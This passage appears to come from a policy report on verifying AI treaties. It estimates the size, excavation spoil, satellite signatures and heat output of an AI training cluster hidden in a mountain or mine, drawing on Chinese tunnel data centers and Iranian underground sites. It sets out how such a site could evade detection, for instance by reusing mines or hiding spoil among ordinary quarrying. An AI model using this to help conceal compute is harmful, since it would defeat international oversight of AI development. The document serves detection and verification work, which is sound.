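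The provincial environment department published environmental impact reports on two 220-kilovolt substations for Huawei's campus: Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *建设项目环境影响报告表*, and Xu (2025), *贵安华为云数据中心 AZ3 马场区域一期项目 220kV 变电站工程环境影响评价报告表*. The 2024 report includes a signed declaration that it contains no state secrets.

### Claims about protection from attack

Tencent and its contractor have been open about wanting protection. Pony Ma, Tencent's founder, called Seven Stars the safest data center in China and said it would hold the company's "best, most vital data". Vertiv says the builders followed a high-grade national civil defense standard. Each entrance has a large metal gate that the company says can survive most disasters and attacks. Facial recognition, security robots and an anti-drone system guard the site.

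These descriptions do not specify how much rock covers the servers or what kind of weapon the gates could withstand. The hill is 100 meters high, so the cover can't be thicker than that, and it gets thinner toward the entrances. Most of the planned servers would be outside the tunnels, without this protection. The servers inside depend on outside air and electricity, which an attacker could cut off.

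A cooling failure would matter more for AI training than for stored data. Tencent could shut its servers down and recover the data later, but a training cluster would have to stop work until someone repaired the cooling, and that delay might be all an attacker wanted. A bunker that protects a company's records may therefore be inadequate for a state that wants to keep training a model during a war.

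### In a mountain, but not hidden

Vertiv lists "high concealment" among the features of Seven Stars. It explains in the case study that the center lies among mountains, keeps its core equipment in tunnels, and runs without staff from day to day. Xinhua likewise says that vegetation makes the site look no different from natural caves from a distance. Both descriptions concern how the site looks to someone in the area, not whether its existence is secret.

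Almost everything else about the site is public. Tencent hinted at the project on 1 April 2018 with a joke announcement of an AI goose farm in Guizhou. State television then broadcast footage of the construction, including the five entrances. Xinhua published an aerial photograph in 2023. The French news agency AFP photographed the center in July 2026 and ran one of the pictures with *En Chine, les centres de données pour l'IA*. Foxconn's tunnel had less publicity, but Cai's *Can China's poorest province achieve its dream* includes a photograph of its entrance.

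The two tunnel sites therefore show that a data center inside a mountain is not necessarily hidden. However, their owners wanted publicity, as the European and American operators did, so neither site shows whether outsiders would have found it without help. The openness of the known sites also doesn't show whether secret ones exist.

Seven Stars shows that by 2018 Chinese contractors could fit out more than 30,000 square meters of tunnel with factory-made modules, cool them mostly with outside air, and run them without staff on site every day. A state program could hire the same companies. The tunnels may also be big enough to matter to a treaty, since the 22 MW estimated above would run about 15,000 H100s, well above Baker and colleagues' threshold.

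None of this is evidence that anyone trains AI models in the hill. Tencent has described the tunnels as a store for its most important data, and built them before large language models became a strategic concern. Storage servers also produce far less heat per square meter of floor space than AI racks do. Converting the tunnels for AI training would require accelerators and new power and cooling equipment, and the outside-air system might not be able to cool such dense racks.

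Gui'an also shows that a state could conceal a cluster's purpose without putting it underground. The average load of the zone's data centers rose by about 150 MW between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which is more than the 100 MW example. One more building among the 27 large centers would attract little attention, and its power use would not reveal its purpose.

Gao and Xiang report that the Chinese government's national platform for monitoring AI capacity covered only 1.45 million of the country's 2.45 million PFLOPS in July 2026. The government built the platform to make better use of computing resources, so the missing capacity may simply belong to owners who have not connected to it. Even if China gave a treaty partner full access to the platform, the partner would still have to account for about 1 million H100-equivalents by other means.

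## Whether a frontier-scale training run fits underground

The biggest AI clusters on the surface have about 25 times as much power as Lefdal has online, and no public record shows a cluster of that size inside rock. But manufacturers publish the dimensions of the equipment, so it is possible to calculate how much room such a cluster would need and compare it with existing caverns and mines.

### How large the biggest clusters are

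Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company documents. In November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which had led in September, was second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was third with 824 MW. These estimates cover only the power available to computing hardware, and Epoch expects about 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

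At a PUE of 1.2, the 1 GW example would deliver 833 MW to its computers, making it about the size of the Abilene site. The 100 MW example would deliver 83 MW, or 8 percent of New Carlisle's capacity. It would be too small for Epoch's list, which generally includes American sites only if they will reach about 100 MW.

The smaller example, at 100 MW, would have been at the frontier in mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the leading data centers then had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and 100 MW of current hardware provides slightly more. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site on its list of planned data centers, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

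A training run can use much less hardware than the data center that hosts it contains. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center, even if no network connects them, and several users may share the hardware. A cavern for one frontier training run might therefore be smaller than the largest surface sites.

### From megawatts to racks

Data centers mount their computers in racks, which are steel cabinets slightly taller than a person. The GB300 NVL72, an NVIDIA design that several manufacturers sell, puts 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one rack. Supermicro's datasheet, *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), gives an operating power of 132 to 140 kW. Lenovo rates its version at 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW. At a round 130 kW per rack, the 100 MW example would need

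100 MW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 0.13 MW ≈ 640 racks

and the 1 GW example about 6,400. These are slight overestimates, because network switches and storage also use some of the power.

A less efficient cooling system would reduce the number of racks slightly. At Epoch's typical ratio of facility power to computing power, 1.3, the 100 MW site could run 590 racks. Newer hardware would reduce the number further. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, put the power draw of NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at 180 to 220 kW, so the site could run 380 to 460 of them. NVIDIA says this rack is already in full production. Chu and colleagues also describe industry plans for racks that draw 1 MW each, of which the site could run only 83.

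The smaller site's 640 GB300 racks would hold about 46,000 GPUs. Each GPU has roughly 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the smaller site would have about 115,000 H100-equivalents and the larger about 1.15 million. If they used H100s instead, the sites would hold 70,000 and 700,000 of them.

The larger total is close to that of Colossus 2, which two Epoch AI sources imply is nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. *AI data centers updates* gives Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia 81,000 H100-equivalents, and *AI data centers* puts that site at 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

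The choice of chip also matters. Horinger's hardware, mostly Huawei's Ascend 910C, uses about 170 MW. A site using NVIDIA GB300 racks would get more than twice as much computing from the same power. A Chinese builder that could not obtain NVIDIA chips would therefore need a larger cavern for the same training run.

### Floor area

The racks themselves take up little room. A Lenovo rack is 0.6 meters wide, 1.07 meters deep and 2.3 meters high. The smaller site's 640 racks would cover 410 square meters, about the size of Olivia's hall at Lefdal, and the larger site's 6,400 racks would cover 4,100 square meters.

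Network equipment adds racks. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes a reference network for 8,192 GPUs, with 256 switches that connect directly to the computers and 36 that connect those switches to one another. At the same ratio, 46,000 GPUs would need about 1,640 switches, or some 160 racks with ten switches in each. If each rack needs 3 square meters, including aisles, 800 racks would occupy 2,400 square meters.

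Power and cooling equipment probably needs more floor space than the computers do. According to Supermicro, one cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers can serve up to eight racks, so the smaller site would need about 80 cabinets. Lenovo specifies a flow of 59 liters per minute per rack for water that arrives at 25°C, and 177 liters at 45°C. The site's pumps would need to move 0.6 to 1.9 cubic meters of water per second. At a speed of 2 meters per second, that would require a supply pipe 0.6 to 1.1 meters across and a return pipe of the same size.

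Transformers, switchgear and batteries also need rooms. Published floor plans vary too much to give a precise figure. If all the supporting equipment took four times as much floor as the racks and aisles, the 100 MW example would need 12,000 square meters.

Area figures for whole data centers are higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that a 10 MW facility fits in roughly 2,000 square meters, a figure taken from Joshua Clymer's project to recognize data centers in satellite images. At that ratio, the 100 MW example would fit in 20,000 square meters and the 1 GW example in 200,000.

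The plans for Lefdal give a similar result. The operator plans about 92 MW of facility power for the 14 chambers on Level 3, which would have a floor area of about 22,400 square meters if they are average-sized for the mine. That is about 24,000 square meters per 100 MW. The true ratio may be a little higher because some of the mine's power and network equipment is on another level.

### How much rock that means

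With 8-meter ceilings, which leave space for pipes and cables above the racks, Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio gives 160,000 cubic meters for the 100 MW example and 1.6 million for the 1 GW example. Intacture's builders removed 63,000 cubic meters of rock for a data center that will draw 6 MW at full size, or 10,500 cubic meters per megawatt. At that much higher rate, the 100 MW example would require excavating 1.05 million cubic meters and the 1 GW example 10.5 million.

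Intacture's ratio is 6.6 times the surface ratio, and most of the gap comes from two differences. One is excavation outside the working galleries, such as access passages. If both galleries are 170 meters long, the project excavated 2.2 times their volume in total.

The other difference is how tightly the builders pack power into the galleries. Intacture has 680 square meters of gallery floor per megawatt, 3.4 times the surface figure. Chapman (2024), in *A Look at the World’s First Data Center in an Active Mine*, described an early plan for 5 MW and about 1,000 racks, an average of 5 kW each. The owners thus planned for more racks than the 100 MW example would need. The galleries are 7 meters high instead of 8, which slightly reduces the gap:

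2.2 × 3.4 × 7/8 ≈ 6.6

An AI cluster would not need Intacture's low power density, so it would take up less space, though it would still need access passages. The surface figure is too low because surface data centers keep their cooling towers, and often their generators and transformers, outside the building. A hardened site would have to put some of this equipment inside the mountain.

The 100 MW example would require excavating an estimated 350,000 to 430,000 cubic meters. This assumes the floor area of a dense data center (20,000 to 24,000 square meters), 8-meter ceilings, and Intacture's factor of 2.2 to allow for other excavation. Multiplying the volume by ten for the 1 GW example probably overstates its needs, because one set of access tunnels can serve many halls.

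| Quantity | 100 MW example | 1 GW example |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 83 MW | 833 MW |
| GB300 racks at 130 kW | 640 | 6,400 |
| H100-equivalents | 115,000 | 1.15 million |
| Floor under the racks alone | 410 m² | 4,100 m² |
| Total floor at the surface ratio | 20,000 m² | 200,000 m² |
| Volume with 8 m ceilings | 160,000 m³ | 1.6 million m³ |
| Rock removed, combined estimate | 350,000–430,000 m³ | 3.5–4.3 million m³ |
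| Rock removed at Intacture's ratio | 1.05 million m³ | 10.5 million m³ |

Denser racks would not shrink these volumes in proportion. If racks drew 1 MW each, the computers would fit in a few rooms, but the site would still need transformers and pumps for 100 MW.

### Caverns and mines that already exist

Some of the largest rooms dug into rock are in hydropower stations. At Baihetan, on the Jinsha River in southwestern China, two underground halls each contain eight 1 GW turbines. Each hall is 438 meters long, up to 34 meters wide and almost 89 meters high, with a volume of about 1.2 million cubic meters. The builders also dug a large network of tunnels and separate caverns for transformers.

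One such hall has more volume than the 100 MW example would need, even at Intacture's ratio. The combined estimate for the 1 GW example equals the volume of three or four halls. Chinese contractors have therefore already excavated on this scale, although dams are built openly over years and there is a known reason for building them in the mountains.

A tall hall is an awkward shape for a data center. Each hall at Baihetan has about 14,000 square meters of floor, so the 1 GW example would need a 15-story building inside one. Parallel tunnels would work better. At Intacture's cross-section of 84 square meters, the smaller site's 160,000 cubic meters would need 1.9 kilometers of tunnel, and the larger site's 1.6 million cubic meters would need 19 kilometers. Engineers also have to leave thick walls of rock between tunnels, so the site would cover a much larger area than the tunnel floors alone.

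Room-and-pillar mines have far more floor space. SubTropolis, a limestone mine in Kansas City that now houses warehouses and offices, covers about 4.5 square kilometers. Its rooms are about 12 meters wide and 5 meters high, with pillars about 7.6 meters square. About 85 percent of this layout is open floor, so the 1 GW example would take up around 5 percent of the mine. The ceilings are high enough for racks but might be too low for large transformers.

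The mines described earlier are large enough too. Lefdal's 120,000 square meters would hold 500 to 600 MW at the floor ratios above, and the roughly 255,000 square meters of galleries in Intacture's mine could hold the 1 GW example. Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou, with more than 30,000 square meters, could hold the 100 MW example. These estimates are based only on floor area, and some of that floor is already in use or unsuitable for computers.

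### Distances between racks

The fastest connections in a GB300 cluster are between GPUs in the same rack. They run over copper cables at the back of the rack and, according to Lenovo, don't extend to other racks. A slower network joins the racks. Teague and colleagues say its copper cables reach about 3 meters and the cheaper kinds of optical link reach roughly 50 meters.

A gallery 12 meters wide has room for about four rows of racks. The smaller site's 640 racks would then fill some 100 meters of gallery, and the larger site's 6,400 would fill nearly a kilometer. Power equipment between the racks would make both galleries longer. The cheaper optical links could not span the larger site. Single-mode fiber, which telephone companies use for long distances, can carry data for several kilometers, but it needs more expensive equipment at each end.

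Distance also adds delay. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometer of fiber, so a message between racks 2 kilometers apart arrives about 10 microseconds later than one between neighboring racks. One training cycle for a large model usually takes seconds. Even with many exchanges in each cycle, programmers can arrange the work so that the racks that communicate most are close together. A long tunnel therefore makes the network more expensive but still feasible.

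Teague and colleagues consider the network a severe obstacle for data centers on the seabed, mainly because technicians must continually clean and reseat its connectors by hand. They judge underwater sites a less likely way to evade a treaty than underground ones, partly because technicians in a mine can walk to the racks.

### Weight, moisture and dust

RDP's *GB300 NVL72*, a vendor's description, lists a loaded GB300 rack at 1.36 tonnes. Hashrate Index, a commercial site, gives about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes) for a Vera Rubin rack. Spread over the rack footprint Lenovo gives, those weights put loads of 2.1 and 2.8 tonnes per square meter on the floor. Sound limestone can typically carry more than a thousand times that before it crushes. Weight would matter more on the upper floors of a building inside a tall cavern, which would need strong columns and beams.

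Moisture is a more practical problem. Lenovo specifies a relative humidity of 20 to 80 percent without condensation, and many mines are more humid than that. Giuliano Peritore, who heads an association of Italian internet providers, had thought mines were too humid for data centers but called Intacture's dolomite "absolutely dry", according to Mining Digital's *Can a 5MW data centre thrive in a mine in the Italian Alps*. Trento's provincial government also cites the dry air as an advantage in *Il vicepresidente Spinelli con il presidente di CINECA in visita* (Provincia autonoma di Trento, 2026). In damper rock, builders can line and drain the tunnels or put the computers in sealed rooms, as Tencent did with containers.

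Rock dust can clog equipment, and metal particles can cause short circuits. Lenovo calls for continuous filtering of room air and finer filters for any air that enters from outside. Miners still work in the mountain that houses Intacture, so quarrying and computing can coexist, at least at the site's present small size.

Liquid cooling makes this easier because less air has to pass the computers. In Lenovo's rack, water removes about 90 percent of the heat and air removes the rest. Chu and colleagues say that Vera Rubin's computing trays are cooled only by liquid and have no fans. But the surrounding equipment warms the air and workers need ventilation, so a tunnel would still need air ducts.

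Altitude is another limit. Lenovo supports its rack only up to 1,524 meters above sea level, and the highest air temperature it allows falls with altitude because thinner air carries away less heat. A site on a high plateau would need modified equipment or more cooling.

### Fire and heavy equipment

A fire is more dangerous in a tunnel than in a surface building because smoke has few ways out and can fill the passages people need for escape. Transformers may contain oil, backup generators need fuel, and lithium batteries can reignite after firefighters have put them out. Builders can reduce the danger with fireproof walls between halls, separate escape routes and shafts that extract smoke. These measures require more excavation than the calculations for racks and aisles allow for, and the exits and smoke shafts need openings on the surface.

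Heavy equipment can be moved underground if the entrance is large enough. Racks are easy to move, and even the 16-tonne units that Lefdal's managers expect would be small beside its 14-meter-wide entrance road. A transformer for a site of this size can weigh more than 100 tonnes, but builders of the Baihetan hydropower plant moved turbine wheels weighing more than 300 tonnes each through access tunnels to its halls. A narrow old mine could be harder to convert than its floor area suggests, because workers might have to widen its entrance and every bend on the way in.

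Lack of space therefore rules out few candidates for a hidden site. An analyst could rule out a 2,000-square-meter bunker for the 100 MW example, but many mines have ten times that floor area. The 1 GW example would need a very large mine or new excavation comparable to a major hydropower project. A mine with enough floor area could still be unusable if it had no way to release heat or bring in electricity.

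## Excavated rock, tunnel entrances and construction work

Digging new rooms for the 100 MW example would bring hundreds of thousands of cubic meters of rock to the surface. Satellites can photograph the dumped rock, the trucks that haul it, and the roads, entrances and concrete needed for construction.

### From the tunnel face to the dump

In hard rock, crews usually drill holes into the end of the tunnel, fill them with explosives and blast. Fans clear the fumes, loaders fill trucks with broken rock, and the trucks drive it out to a dump. The fragments no longer fit together, so they take up more room than the solid rock did. The ratio between the two volumes, called the bulking factor, varies with the type of rock and the size of the fragments. The calculations here assume a factor of 1.5 and trucks that hold 15 cubic meters of loose rock, or about 26 tonnes of limestone. At the lowest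 of the earlier excavation estimates, the 100 MW example would need

160,000 m³ × 1.5 ÷ 15 m³ = 16,000 truckloads

| Site and estimate | Solid rock | Loose rock | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, surface ratio | 160,000 m³ | 240,000 m³ | 16,000 |
| 100 MW, combined estimate | 350,000–430,000 m³ | 525,000–645,000 m³ | 35,000–43,000 |
| 100 MW, Intacture's ratio | 1.05 million m³ | 1.6 million m³ | 105,000 |
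| 1 GW, surface ratio | 1.6 million m³ | 2.4 million m³ | 160,000 |
| 1 GW, combined estimate | 3.5–4.3 million m³ | 5.3–6.5 million m³ | 350,000–430,000 |
| 1 GW, Intacture's ratio | 10.5 million m³ | 15.8 million m³ | 1.05 million |

The combined estimate, the most realistic of the three, implies a dump of about 600,000 cubic meters for the smaller site. Piled 10 meters deep, the rock would cover 6 hectares, or about eight soccer fields. The larger site's dump would cover 60 hectares.

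The digging also takes months or years. If each blast advances a tunnel of Intacture's cross-section by 4 meters, it yields 34 truckloads of rock. Crews blasting once a day at each of four tunnel faces would finish the smaller site in 9 to 11 months and send out about 130 loads a day. At the same pace, the larger site would take seven to nine years. Opening more faces would speed up the work, but 40 faces would send out a truck about every minute, day and night.

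### Measuring a spoil pile

The simplest method is to trace a pile's outline on images taken months apart. *Natanz spoil piles* does this in an animation of three years of dumping beside an Iranian nuclear plant, and uses the piles' growth as a guide to the scale of the underground work.

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 meters across, so a 6-hectare rock dump would cover about 600 of them, but a tunnel entrance 6 meters wide would be narrower than one. In a commercial image with half-meter pixels, the same entrance would be 12 pixels wide, and an analyst could count the trucks outside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

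An outline gives only the area of a pile. To get its height, analysts use a stereo pair, two images of the same ground from different angles. High points shift between the two images more than low ones do, and software converts the shifts into a grid of heights called an elevation model. The volume comes from subtracting an earlier model from a later one:

V = Σ (h₂ − h₁) × a

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of a grid cell before and after dumping, and a is the cell's area.

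The height error is roughly the error in matching points between the images, divided by the ratio of the distance between the two camera positions to their height above the ground. With a matching error of 0.25 meters and a ratio of 0.5, the height error is about 0.5 meters. Shadows, steep slopes and errors in the satellites' recorded positions often raise it to a meter or more.

Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of cells, but an error that shifts the whole model up or down doesn't. A 1-meter shift would change the measured volume of the 6-hectare dump by 60,000 cubic meters, or 10 percent. If the builder had spread the same rock 3 meters deep over 20 hectares, a 1-meter shift would change the measured volume by a third.

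Analysts also need to know how the ground was shaped before the dumping began. If no stereo pair from that time exists, they may have to use a coarse global elevation model, such as the one from the 2000 space shuttle radar mission. Its heights can be wrong by several meters, which might make a shallow dump impossible to measure.

### From a pile to the space underground

Dividing the pile's volume by the bulking factor gives the volume of solid rock removed, but the site's capacity remains uncertain even if the pile's volume is known exactly. For a pile of 600,000 cubic meters, bulking factors of 1.3 to 1.7 give 350,000 to 460,000 cubic meters of solid rock. If access passages and other excavation took up the same share as at Intacture, the working halls would have a volume of 160,000 to 210,000 cubic meters. That would provide 20,000 to 26,000 square meters of floor with 8-meter ceilings,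 or 32,000 to 42,000 with 5-meter ceilings. At the floor ratios for dense data centers, the site could house about 80 to 210 MW.

A spoil pile can be smaller than the excavation that produced it, because builders use the rock for road beds, concrete and earth cover over entrances, or truck it away. It can also contain rock from road grading and hillside cuts rather than from tunnels.

The volume of a spoil pile doesn't show how deep the rooms are or how they are laid out. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Washington research center CSIS, notes that tunnels running level, upward or downward would produce about the same amount of spoil.

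### Entrances, roads and concrete

To build an adit, workers usually first cut a notch into the hillside to expose a firm rock face. They then build a portal, the reinforced mouth of the tunnel, and sometimes extend it outward and cover the extension with earth. The width of a portal, which can be measured on images, limits the size of the equipment that can pass through it. Several portals far apart may mean that the complex is large, or only that it has spare exits.

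Heavy trucks need wide roads with gentle slopes and bends. A concrete plant, with its silos and heaps of sand and gravel, suggests that crews have begun lining the tunnels. Remote sites also need housing for workers and a separate store for explosives. Ventilation shafts are harder to spot because they may reach the surface as small structures far from the tunnel entrances.

A road tunnel or a hydropower station produces most of the same traces, so they seldom reveal what the rooms are for.

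### Pickaxe Mountain

Analysts have practiced these methods for six years at Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La. It lies 2 kilometers south of the Natanz plant, where Iran enriched uranium in spinning machines called centrifuges. After an explosion and fire destroyed a surface building for assembling centrifuges in July 2020, Iran announced that it would build an underground replacement, so analysts knew where to look from the start.

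Few measurements have been published. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023), an Associated Press report, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies found four entrances at the site, two on the east side and two on the west, each about 6 meters wide and 8 meters tall. A rectangular tunnel of that size would produce about 72,000 cubic meters of loose rock per kilometer. The report also describes three large spoil mounds but doesn't give their volumes, so readers can't use them to calculate how much tunnel was dug.

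The center used the size of the piles and other satellite data to estimate that the facility was 80 to 100 meters deep. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that has followed the site since 2020, estimates a depth of 100 meters or more, according to CP24's *What is Pickaxe Mountain, the Iranian nuclear-linked site threatened by Trump* (2026). CSIS considers the depth hard to assess accurately. The height of the mountain above the portals limits how much rock can cover a level tunnel, but a sloping tunnel could lead to rooms with more or less cover.

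Estimates of floor space are no more certain. Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022) argued in *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* that the mountain is large enough for a complex much larger than the destroyed building, but the mountain's size doesn't show how much Iran has dug.

The spoil has also misled analysts about timing. *Imagery Update* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) reported in May 2022 that the piles had hardly changed since the previous November. It also identified a probable concrete plant and probable equipment for spraying concrete onto tunnel walls. It concluded that the digging was largely complete and that the site might be ready for initial operation that year.

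By October, two of the three piles had grown. Albright and Burkhard's second *Imagery Update* (November 2022) reported a fourth entrance and considerable growth in a pile near the western portals. Some of that rock could have come from the new entrance, but the pile's extent and color suggested that workers were tunneling deeper into the mountain. Water appeared to be flowing from two portals, which may have been a sign of problems with the rock. Hardly anyone still expected the site to open in 2022.

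In September 2025, a few months after American strikes on Iran's other nuclear sites, observers disagreed about whether the digging had sped up. Kurdistan24's *After U.S. Strikes, Iran Increases Work at Mysterious Underground Site* relays a Washington Post review that found a noticeable increase in excavated material. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, saw neither expansion nor acceleration. They thought the pile had shifted because workers were finishing one eastern portal and covering the extension of the other with rock. CSIS, however, says excavation sped up that summer. Elevation models from before and after could have shown whether workers had added rock to the pile or only moved it around.

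Activity rose sharply in 2026. CSIS combined six years of SAR and Sentinel-2 images with sharper ones from 9 July and 9 August. Flat, undisturbed desert looks dark on radar, while walls, graded roads and other hard surfaces look bright. CSIS divided the work into three phases:

- From 2020 to April 2024, crews did the heavy construction, and the amount of bare soil changed significantly.
- From then until January 2026, the images showed fewer changes.
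- After January 2026, radar reflections grew stronger along every road while the area of bare soil shrank, which suggested heavy use of existing ground instead of new digging.

The sharper images supported this interpretation. They showed that workers had laid new concrete on the roads and around the portals, and had flattened or removed some of the spoil. An analyst who first looked at the site in August 2026 would therefore have underestimated how much digging had taken place.

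The eastern tunnel entrances were clear on 1 April, but grey earth partly blocked them by 22 April, according to Iran International's *Iran tells vessels Strait of Hormuz ports ready to provide maritime services* (2026). In late November, President Trump said the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" in the area.

CSIS judged that the site was probably not yet ready to enrich uranium, because construction continued and the only visible vehicles were for construction. It could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have never entered the site, according to *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Gambrell, 2026). Analysts have known the site's location all along, but six years of images have not established its floor area or purpose.

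### A new site at Behjatabad

Outside analysts have since found another Iranian site that the government had not announced. It lies near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometers from both Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that work became visible in December 2025. A road from an administrative area appeared in January, a tunnel began to appear on the eastern edge in April, and a western one followed about two months later. An image from 24 November showed at least four active entrances, checkpoints, a perimeter wall and an apparent explosives store.

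The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security publicized the site on 25 November and credited another analyst, Ben Tzion Macales, with identifying it first. The Institute publicized it about 11 months after the first visible work, though governments may have known earlier. By my estimate above, excavating from four faces could create enough space for the 100 MW example in about the same time.

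The site's purpose remains unknown. The Institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. An analyst at another research group told Cook the location and entrances resembled those of Iranian missile bases.

### Mines that already exist

A builder who moves into an existing mine or cavern can avoid most of this digging. Teague and colleagues raise the possibility that a data center could be built in a mine or excavated cavity, with the construction disguised as civil or mining work. Several mines described earlier have enough floor space for the 100 MW example, so converting one might produce little or no spoil.

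An active mine would also make new digging harder to recognize. Intacture's 63,000 cubic meters of rock would be only about 6,300 truckloads, and trucks were already hauling dolomite from that mine. The combined estimate for the 100 MW example is about a million tonnes of rock, which would stand out at a small quarry, but the largest open-pit mines move that much within days. Spoil is therefore good evidence of a new excavation in places with little other digging, but not in mining districts.

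Conversion still requires construction, such as widening entrances, digging escape shafts and supporting weak ceilings. A concrete floor 30 centimeters thick across 20,000 square meters would take 6,000 cubic meters of concrete, or about 750 loads in 8-cubic-meter mixer trucks. That is less than a twentieth of the lowest estimate for spoil traffic, so an analyst with only occasional images could easily miss these trips. Deliveries of transformers, pumps and cooling equipment would add to the traffic and look odd at a mine that had stopped producing.

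Another set of tunnels beside Pickaxe Mountain is an example of reuse. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex* describes these tunnels as separate from the new complex and much smaller. Iran built them in 2007 and left them dormant for more than a decade. When activity resumed around 2020, analysts saw changes at the entrances, including security buildings, movable roadblocks and an extension with alcoves. In August 2025, workers were reinforcing the entrances with thick concrete slabs and burying them in soil. Analysts noticed these changes without a new spoil pile to draw their attention, but they were already watching the area because of Natanz, and they still don't know what the tunnels contain.

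Old images and mining records would help with less famous places. An analyst could list the mines and caverns large enough for a cluster and check each for new roads, fences, shafts or different kinds of trucks. At an active mine, they could also compare the rock leaving the site with its reported production. Both methods depend on good records, which a state hiding a cluster might control. Scher and Thiergart suggest adapting existing geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, which could pick up blasting or digging even where a mine's ordinary output hides the excavated rock.

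## How the heat gets out and where it shows

A cluster in a converted mine may leave no spoil heap, but it releases as much heat as it would on the surface. The surrounding rock absorbs some of this heat at first. Nearly all the rest has to leave as warm water, water vapor or warm air, and each of these needs equipment or openings that an outsider might see.

### How much heat the rock can absorb

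A warm tunnel heats the rock next to it, and later heat has to pass through that warmed layer to reach cooler rock. The layer thickens with time, so the flow slows down. If the walls of a long, round tunnel stay at a fixed temperature, each meter of tunnel loses heat to the rock at a rate of approximately

q(t) ≈ 2πk ΔT ÷ ln(1 + √(παt/a²))

Here k is the rock's conductivity, ΔT is how much warmer the walls are than the undisturbed rock, a is the tunnel's radius and t is the time since heating began. The diffusivity α measures how quickly a temperature change spreads through the rock. It equals k divided by the product of the rock's density and specific heat.

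The calculation assumes rock with a conductivity of 3 watts per meter per degree and a density of 2,700 kilograms per cubic meter, and walls 20°C warmer than the rock. The radius is 5 meters, which gives almost the same cross-section as Intacture's galleries. The specific heat is 840 joules per kilogram per degree, the value given for any rock in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003), a reissue of a 1986 Army manual.

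| Time since heating began | Heat absorbed per meter | Tunnel needed for 100 MW | Tunnel needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.3 kW | 30 km | 300 km |
| 1 month | 0.75 kW | 130 km | 1,300 km |
| 1 year | 0.32 kW | 320 km | 3,200 km |
| 10 years | 0.18 kW | 560 km | 5,600 km |

Each meter of tunnel absorbs about half a kilowatt, averaged over the first year. To remove a year's heat by conduction alone, the 100 MW example would therefore need about 200 km of tunnel, and the 1 GW example about 2,000 km. The 100 MW site's halls would fill only about 2 km of tunnel this size. If the walls of those 2 km had to absorb all the heat, they would warm by 20 degrees in about 15 minutes.

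The air in the halls would overheat even sooner. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, each square meter of wall in an empty chamber absorbs only 6 to 8 watts from still air for each degree that the air is warmer than the wall. At that rate, the air would have to be at least 200 degrees hotter than the rock for the walls to absorb 100 MW. Fans would improve the transfer, but the rock behind the walls would still heat up.

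These lengths are also too short for a real site, because the formula assumes a single tunnel in unlimited rock. Parallel halls would warm the rock between them from both sides. The Army's calculations also leave out moving groundwater, which could carry off more heat, but that heat might then appear in a spring or stream.

Rock conducts heat so slowly that in a year the heat spreads only about 13 meters from the tunnel wall, and it would take decades to reach the surface through 100 meters of rock. A thermal image of the hillside directly above the halls would probably show nothing unusual, so analysts need to look where pipes and air shafts come out.

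### Heat stores in Cold War bunkers

The designers of American military bunkers expected to seal them off from the outside during an attack, which could last from minutes to days according to the 1986 manual. Rivers and ponds are vulnerable, so the bunkers needed their own cooling supply. The manual's chapter *Waste Heat Disposal* mentions studies of storing the heat in water, brine, rock and ice.

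The U.S. Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983) gives a rule for sizing a tank or flooded cavern. In metric units, each megawatt-hour of heat needs about 900/ΔT cubic meters of water, where ΔT is the allowed temperature rise in degrees Celsius. With a 30-degree rise, the 100 MW example would need 72,000 cubic meters a day. A reservoir as large as its computer halls could absorb the heat for just over two days. A week's supply would take about 500,000 cubic meters, more than the total volume of rock excavated in the combined estimate.

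Ice takes up less room because it absorbs heat as it melts. Boiling the water shrinks the store further, but the steam then has to escape.

These stores worked because the bunkers used little power. One of the Army's example systems supplies 10 kW for 60 days. The 100 MW example would use that much energy in under nine minutes.

Between attacks, hardened sites released their heat outside. A U.S. Army manual describes pipes that carry warm water to an ordinary, unprotected cooling tower on the surface, even for "superhard" sites, which are buried deep enough to survive the strongest blasts in the manual. A heat store could keep a cluster running through a short emergency but could not hide the heat of a months-long training run.

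### Warm water, evaporation and warm air

For warm water or air, the flow needed to carry away heat at a rate P is

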